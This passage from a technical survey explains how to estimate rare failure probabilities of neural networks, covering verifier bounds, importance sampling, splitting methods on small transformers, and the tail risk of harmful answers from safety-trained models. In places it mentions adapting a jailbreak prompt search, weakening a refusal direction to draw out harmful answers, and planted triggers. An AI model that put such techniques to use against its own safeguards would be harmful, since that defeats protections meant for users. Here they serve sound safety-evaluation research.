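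Long moves work better if the analyst knows roughly where the other regions are. For example, if a property is symmetric in left and right, a move that mirrors the input can carry a particle from one violating region to the other. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes a more general change, a branching version of the algorithm. It is meant to remedy ergodicity problems, in which a Markov chain fails to explore all of its target, and which the shape of the input domain or the score can cause. The query limit applies to any such version that learns about the network only by running it.

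### Bounds from verification

A verifier can avoid the query limit because it uses the network's weights. The mixed-integer search for dominating points does not need a slope to follow, and it would find B before A because B is closer to the mean. But this search is practical only for small networks. On the MNIST classifier with 40 hidden units, Bai and colleagues took a week to find the first 100 dominating points and stopped before the search was complete.

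Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, use a verifier to calculate the violating fraction of a box exactly. Their algorithm is a form of branch and bound:

1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains a violation. If it does not, the violating fraction is 0.
2. Otherwise, ask whether the box contains any input that obeys the property. If it does not, the fraction is 1.
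3. Otherwise, cut the box in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

In a small example with two inputs, they applied this to a grid of 10,201 points and found 8,951 violations, or 87.7%.

The same procedure can still bound p if it stops early. By then, the verifier has proved some boxes entirely safe and others entirely violating, and the rest are undecided. The total probability of the violating boxes is a lower bound on p, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. Both bounds are certain because they do not depend on a score, moves or random draws, and they also account for violations caused by planted triggers.

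This method is useful for rare violations, however, only if the undecided boxes have a very small total probability. To show that p is below 10^-9, the verifier must settle all but a billionth of the region. With 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range once produces 2^784 boxes, so the method depends on the verifier settling very large boxes without splitting them. Marzari and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They report that their exact algorithm cannot handle even moderately large networks.

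They therefore also propose a randomized version, CountingProVe. It cuts the box in two, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for the exact algorithm. It then doubles the exact algorithm's result once for each cut, to make up for the discarded sides. Each cut goes through the median of a sample of violations, so that both sides contain roughly equal numbers of them. An uneven cut makes the result more variable but does not change its mean.

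This gives an unbiased estimate, so Markov's inequality again provides a lower bound on p. Applying the method to the inputs that obey the property and subtracting the resulting lower bound from 1 gives an upper bound on p. But if the bound on the safe fraction is even 1% too low, the upper bound on p is at least 1%, which is too loose to show whether a network fails once in a billion inputs.

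## Rare outputs of language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. An analyst may want to know how often random text makes the model choose a particular token, or how often the model answers a particular question harmfully. Most of the moves described so far do not work on text, because text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

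### Inputs without small steps

A pixel can change by a thousandth of its range, but the smallest possible change to a text replaces a whole token. No text lies between one that ends in a colon and one that ends in a comma, and the model may predict completely different words after each, so the score jumps from one text to the next. A splitting run would therefore reject most replacements once it reached a high level, as in the SHA-256 example.

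Gradients are also less reliable. If each token is represented as a one-hot vector (a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else), one backward pass from a logit estimates the effect of replacing the token at any position with any other token. But the estimate assumes that the logit changes at a constant rate all the way to the new token, which may not be true in a network with several layers.

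### A benchmark for small transformers

Wu and Hilton used transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and was trained on web text and Python code. The models always output the token with the largest logit, so only the input is random. For a target token t, the violation probability p is the chance that the model outputs t when given a random text. A natural score is the logit of t minus the largest other logit.

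They defined eight input distributions, with texts of 21 to 34 tokens:

- hexadecimal strings;
- capitalised fragments of Python names;
- Python tokens that start with "if";
- Python tokens that end with a colon;
- capital letters after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:";
- English words;
- Spanish words;
- a template of the form "A for … R for …", with random words that start with the right letters.

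In all eight distributions, the random tokens are independent. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with reference probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, estimated from 2^32 random texts. Each method had a budget of about 65,536 (2^16) model runs, with which plain sampling would average at most 0.66 hits per target. They developed the methods on four distributions and kept the other four for the final test, which gave similar results.

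### Two importance samplers

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives each position i in the text its own biasing distribution,

q_i(x_i) ∝ π_i(x_i) exp(g_i(x_i)/T),

where π_i is the original distribution at that position and g_i(x_i) is the average gradient of the target logit for token x_i there. A lower temperature T favours tokens with high gradients more strongly. The average has to be over texts drawn from q, so the method alternates. It draws 256 texts from the current q, updates a running average of the gradients, computes a new q, and repeats this 256 times. The weight of a text is the product of the ratios π_i/q_i over all positions.

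ITGIS adjusts each position separately, so it can't favour combinations of tokens. Suppose the model outputs the target only when the last two input tokens match, and it treats all tokens alike. By symmetry, every token has the same average effect, so q stays equal to π0 and ITGIS does no better than plain sampling.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole text instead. With M(x) for the target logit, its biasing distribution is

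q(x) = π0(x) exp(M(x)/T) / Z.

A Markov chain draws texts from this distribution as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current text.
2. Compute the gradient g of the target logit at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token x' with probability proportional to π_i(x') exp(g(x')/T).
4. Accept or reject the new text with the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

Wu and Hilton adapted this proposal from an attack that searches for prompts that break a model's safety training. They note that any such search method can be used for importance sampling if the analyst can compute the weights.

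Wu and Hilton estimate the constant Z in the weights from the same texts, using the fact that the average of exp(−M/T) under q is 1/Z. Substituting this into the weighted estimate gives

p̂ = Σ 1{t wins} e^(−M(x_j)/T) / Σ e^(−M(x_j)/T).

Wu and Hilton's pseudocode inverts the weight, but the formula in their text is correct. The method is self-normalized importance sampling, so the estimate is not exactly unbiased, and the lower bound from Markov's inequality does not apply. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error comes from steps other than estimating Z. MHIS ran the model about 98,000 times per target, 1.5 times the stated budget, because it discards the first third of each walk.

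### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) does not search for texts that produce the target. It works on the model's final activations, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes all the logits by a linear formula:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random texts and record the activations.
2. Whiten them, which means applying a linear transformation that gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1 and removes all correlations.
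3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target token wins.
4. Split each activation into a part a along this vector and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of combinations for which the target wins.

The last step covers n² (about 4.3 billion) combinations without checking each one. Every other token excludes a half-space, so the activations that give the target the highest logit form a convex set. For a given b, the values of a that put the activation in this set form a single interval, so the method can count them quickly in a sorted list. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, the vector from step 3 would be the only dominating point.

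How many texts QLD saves depends on how evenly a and b contribute. Suppose both are independent standard Gaussian numbers and p is 10^-9. If they contribute equally, QLD needs about p^(−1/2), or 32,000, texts to expect a hit. If b counts twice as much as a, it needs about p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only a matters, it needs a billion, the same as plain sampling.

QLD also treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a and b each take an extreme value on one text in a thousand, but never on the same text. QLD would still pair the extreme values and estimate a one-in-a-million probability of both occurring together. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance samplers. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

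### The ranking and its dependence on model size

Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

It depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so it treats 10^-9 and 10^-5 alike. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
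|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD at every size. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less linear and depend more on combinations of tokens. The results on the "A for …" template fit this explanation, with MHIS having a loss of 0.55 on the four-layer model and ITGIS 2.30. On Spanish words, however, ITGIS did better than MHIS at every size.

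Even the best of these averages corresponds to large errors. An estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would have a loss of 1.48. The Gaussian fit, which resembles the approximation Li and colleagues used for handwritten characters, was barely better than a constant.

The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and the importance samplers often produced zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate p̂ with a·p̂^c + b before scoring it, choosing the three constants to minimize the loss against the reference probabilities. They left the target being scored out of the fit, but a tester who does not know the probabilities could not fit the constants.

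Although QLD did worse, Wu and Hilton remain interested in similar methods. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a bad output. With an importance sampler, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. A method like QLD might also lower the probability of failures that nobody can find by searching.

### Splitting in activation space

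GA-AMLS, the splitting method of Parulekar and Liu, also whitens 65,536 recorded activations and models each coordinate as an independent Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom. This distribution has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Under this model, a coordinate exceeds 6 about once in 1,100 draws, compared with about once in a billion for a standard Gaussian.

The run starts from 2,000 of the recorded activations. Each level is the 60th percentile of the current scores, so about 40% of the particles survive, and reaching a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels. At each level, every particle makes 900 Langevin moves. With hard levels, the drift follows only the fitted distribution, so it keeps particles among plausible activations. In tuning, random-walk moves gave about twice the loss of Langevin moves even with twice as many steps, and replacing the Student-t with a Gaussian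 multiplied the loss by about five.

Each move computes only the last step of the model, from activation to logits, but a run makes about 40 million moves. On the two-layer model, one estimate took about 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD.

### Why the ranking reverses

To score estimates of zero without adjusting them, Parulekar and Liu introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

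p^(α−2) ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p̂ = 0. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. The penalties with ε = 0 are:

| Error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
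| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low. At α = 2, a few of these outweigh many overestimates, so QLD comes out ahead. The average losses with small positive values of ε were:

| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
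| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on the two-layer model at α = 1.5 because of the hexadecimal strings. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averages 19 and QLD averages 52.

In Parulekar and Liu's results, the two importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, do far worse than QLD, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's ranking. This is partly because Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug that had made QLD less accurate, but mainly because they score estimates of zero without adjusting them. At α = 2, an estimate of zero receives a penalty of about 3,000 when the true probability is 10^-9 and about 30 million when it is 10^-5. The average scores for ITGIS and MHIS therefore mostly reflect how often they return zero for the more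 common targets.

The appropriate penalty depends on how the estimate will be used. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm, and an α of 1.5 for comparing methods.

### Errors in the fitted distribution

Parulekar and Liu tested how much errors in the fit affect the estimates, using 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal distribution. With a Gaussian fit, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The share fell to 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and zero with three. With five degrees of freedom, letting all coordinates become extreme together instead of independently removed the one remaining underestimate of that size. The choice of fit made little difference for two other distributions.

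Repeating a run does not reveal these errors. Five runs on the same token typically agreed to within 25%, but the errors across tokens had a standard deviation of between a factor of five and about 1,000. Parulekar and Liu also found that the score became nearly independent of its earlier values within tens of moves, so they attribute the errors to the fitted distribution rather than the moves.

Some activations that the sampler reaches may not correspond to any text. The fitted distribution may also give the wrong probability to activations that real text does produce. For example, if a hidden trigger appears in one text in ten million, the 65,536 recorded activations will almost certainly include none that it causes. Working in activation space therefore does not remove the problem of isolated violations.

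The reference probabilities are also uncertain, since a reference of 10^-9 is based on about four hits. Wu and Hilton also selected targets by their references, so the rarest targets probably include tokens that happened to get more hits than expected. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the least certain references, and GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. It still did better on all three models for targets with 50 to 200 hits, or probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 × 10^-8, but QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models for targets with at least 2,000 hits.

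All this evidence comes from models with at most four layers, tested with independent input tokens and single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety guarantees.

A distribution can sometimes be calculated instead of fitted. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026) that does this for wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. It computes the mean, variance and higher-order statistics of the activations layer by layer, without sampling any inputs. It can be more accurate than Monte Carlo for the same amount of computation, including for low-probability events. But its guarantees apply to random networks, and training gives a network structure that the calculation does not account for.

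### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

In ordinary use, a language model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt and estimate the probability that the answer is harmful. They put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training and used another model to judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

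The judge's errors matter more as harmful answers become rarer. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. More sampling would not bring the estimate below 10^-4. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes.

Importance sampling requires a modified model that gives harmful answers more often but otherwise resembles the original. The modification changes the original model's activations as it runs, for example by partly removing a direction associated with refusals. An answer's weight is the product, over its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the modified model's. To control the weights, each token can be sampled from a mixture of the two models, and the original model can take over after a certain number of tokens. The cross-entropy method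 chooses the strength of the modification, the proportions of the mixture, and the number of tokens before the switch.

The mixture gives less protection than the defensive mixture described earlier, because it applies to every token separately. If half of the mixture comes from the original model, the weight of a single token is at most 2, but the weight of 20 tokens can reach 2^20, or about a million.

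Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10^-4. Their reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, which are too few to check estimates for much rarer outputs. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^-12, and for a reworded version it was 1.5 × 10^-3. Plain sampling can confirm the larger estimate, but 10,000 samples without a harmful answer would only show that the smaller probability is below 3 × 10^-4. The modified model might also fail to produce some kinds of harmful answer that the original can give.

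In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues also study whole answers, but they sample them with a Markov chain. As in MHIS, the chain's target favours high scores, though the chain changes the model's answer instead of its input. They want to estimate probabilities and also explore what the rare answers have in common. Their experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories, not their harmfulness. Parulekar and Liu point out that this approach has to generate complete texts repeatedly.

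### Splitting partly written answers

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so a splitting algorithm can copy a promising partial answer and have the model complete each copy, just as it copies partial runs of the driving simulator.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. At fixed points in the text, its algorithm sorts the unfinished answers into groups, gives each group about the same number of copies, and divides each group's total weight equally among its copies. For example, if a group of two answers with a weight of 0.01 each becomes 25 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.0008. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers, and it is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups.

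The grouping affects the variance. The harm score poorly predicts how an answer will end when only a few words have been written, so Liu and colleagues first group answers by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later. They tested this on a small story-writing model with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10^-5 of writing a toxic story. With 14,336 samples, the best version was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by score alone was 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Applying the same efficiency formula to the spread they report for the method of Angell and colleagues gives about 0.6, so that method also did worse than plain sampling on this task.

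These gains are modest, and the reference value comes from only 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is 28%. Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on larger models, but the harmful answers were less rare. For one type of request, the probability was 2.6%, and plain sampling with the same 1,024 samples would already have a relative error of 19%.

Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when the definition of a violation changes after the run. When they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their old samples, their estimates stayed within 15% of the reference. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were up to 58% too low because its biasing distribution had concentrated on the original violations and rarely produced the newly included ones.

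### From test prompts to deployment

A model in use meets far more prompts than any test includes. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts for which the probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. Among n independent prompts, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If one prompt in a million exceeds τ, a million prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt, but a test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly include none. The analyst then has to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Estimating each prompt's risk directly would have taken too many samples, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in. This probability can be much lower than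 the total probability of all harmful answers.

Angell and colleagues propose using their own estimates instead. They generated 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, estimated the risk of all 7,725 prompts, and used a random 30% to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy. The predicted group was only 2.3 times as large as the group used to predict it, and a random split would almost always put rewordings of the same request in both. A forecast from a few thousand test prompts to billions of real ones would depend much more on the assumed shape of the tail.
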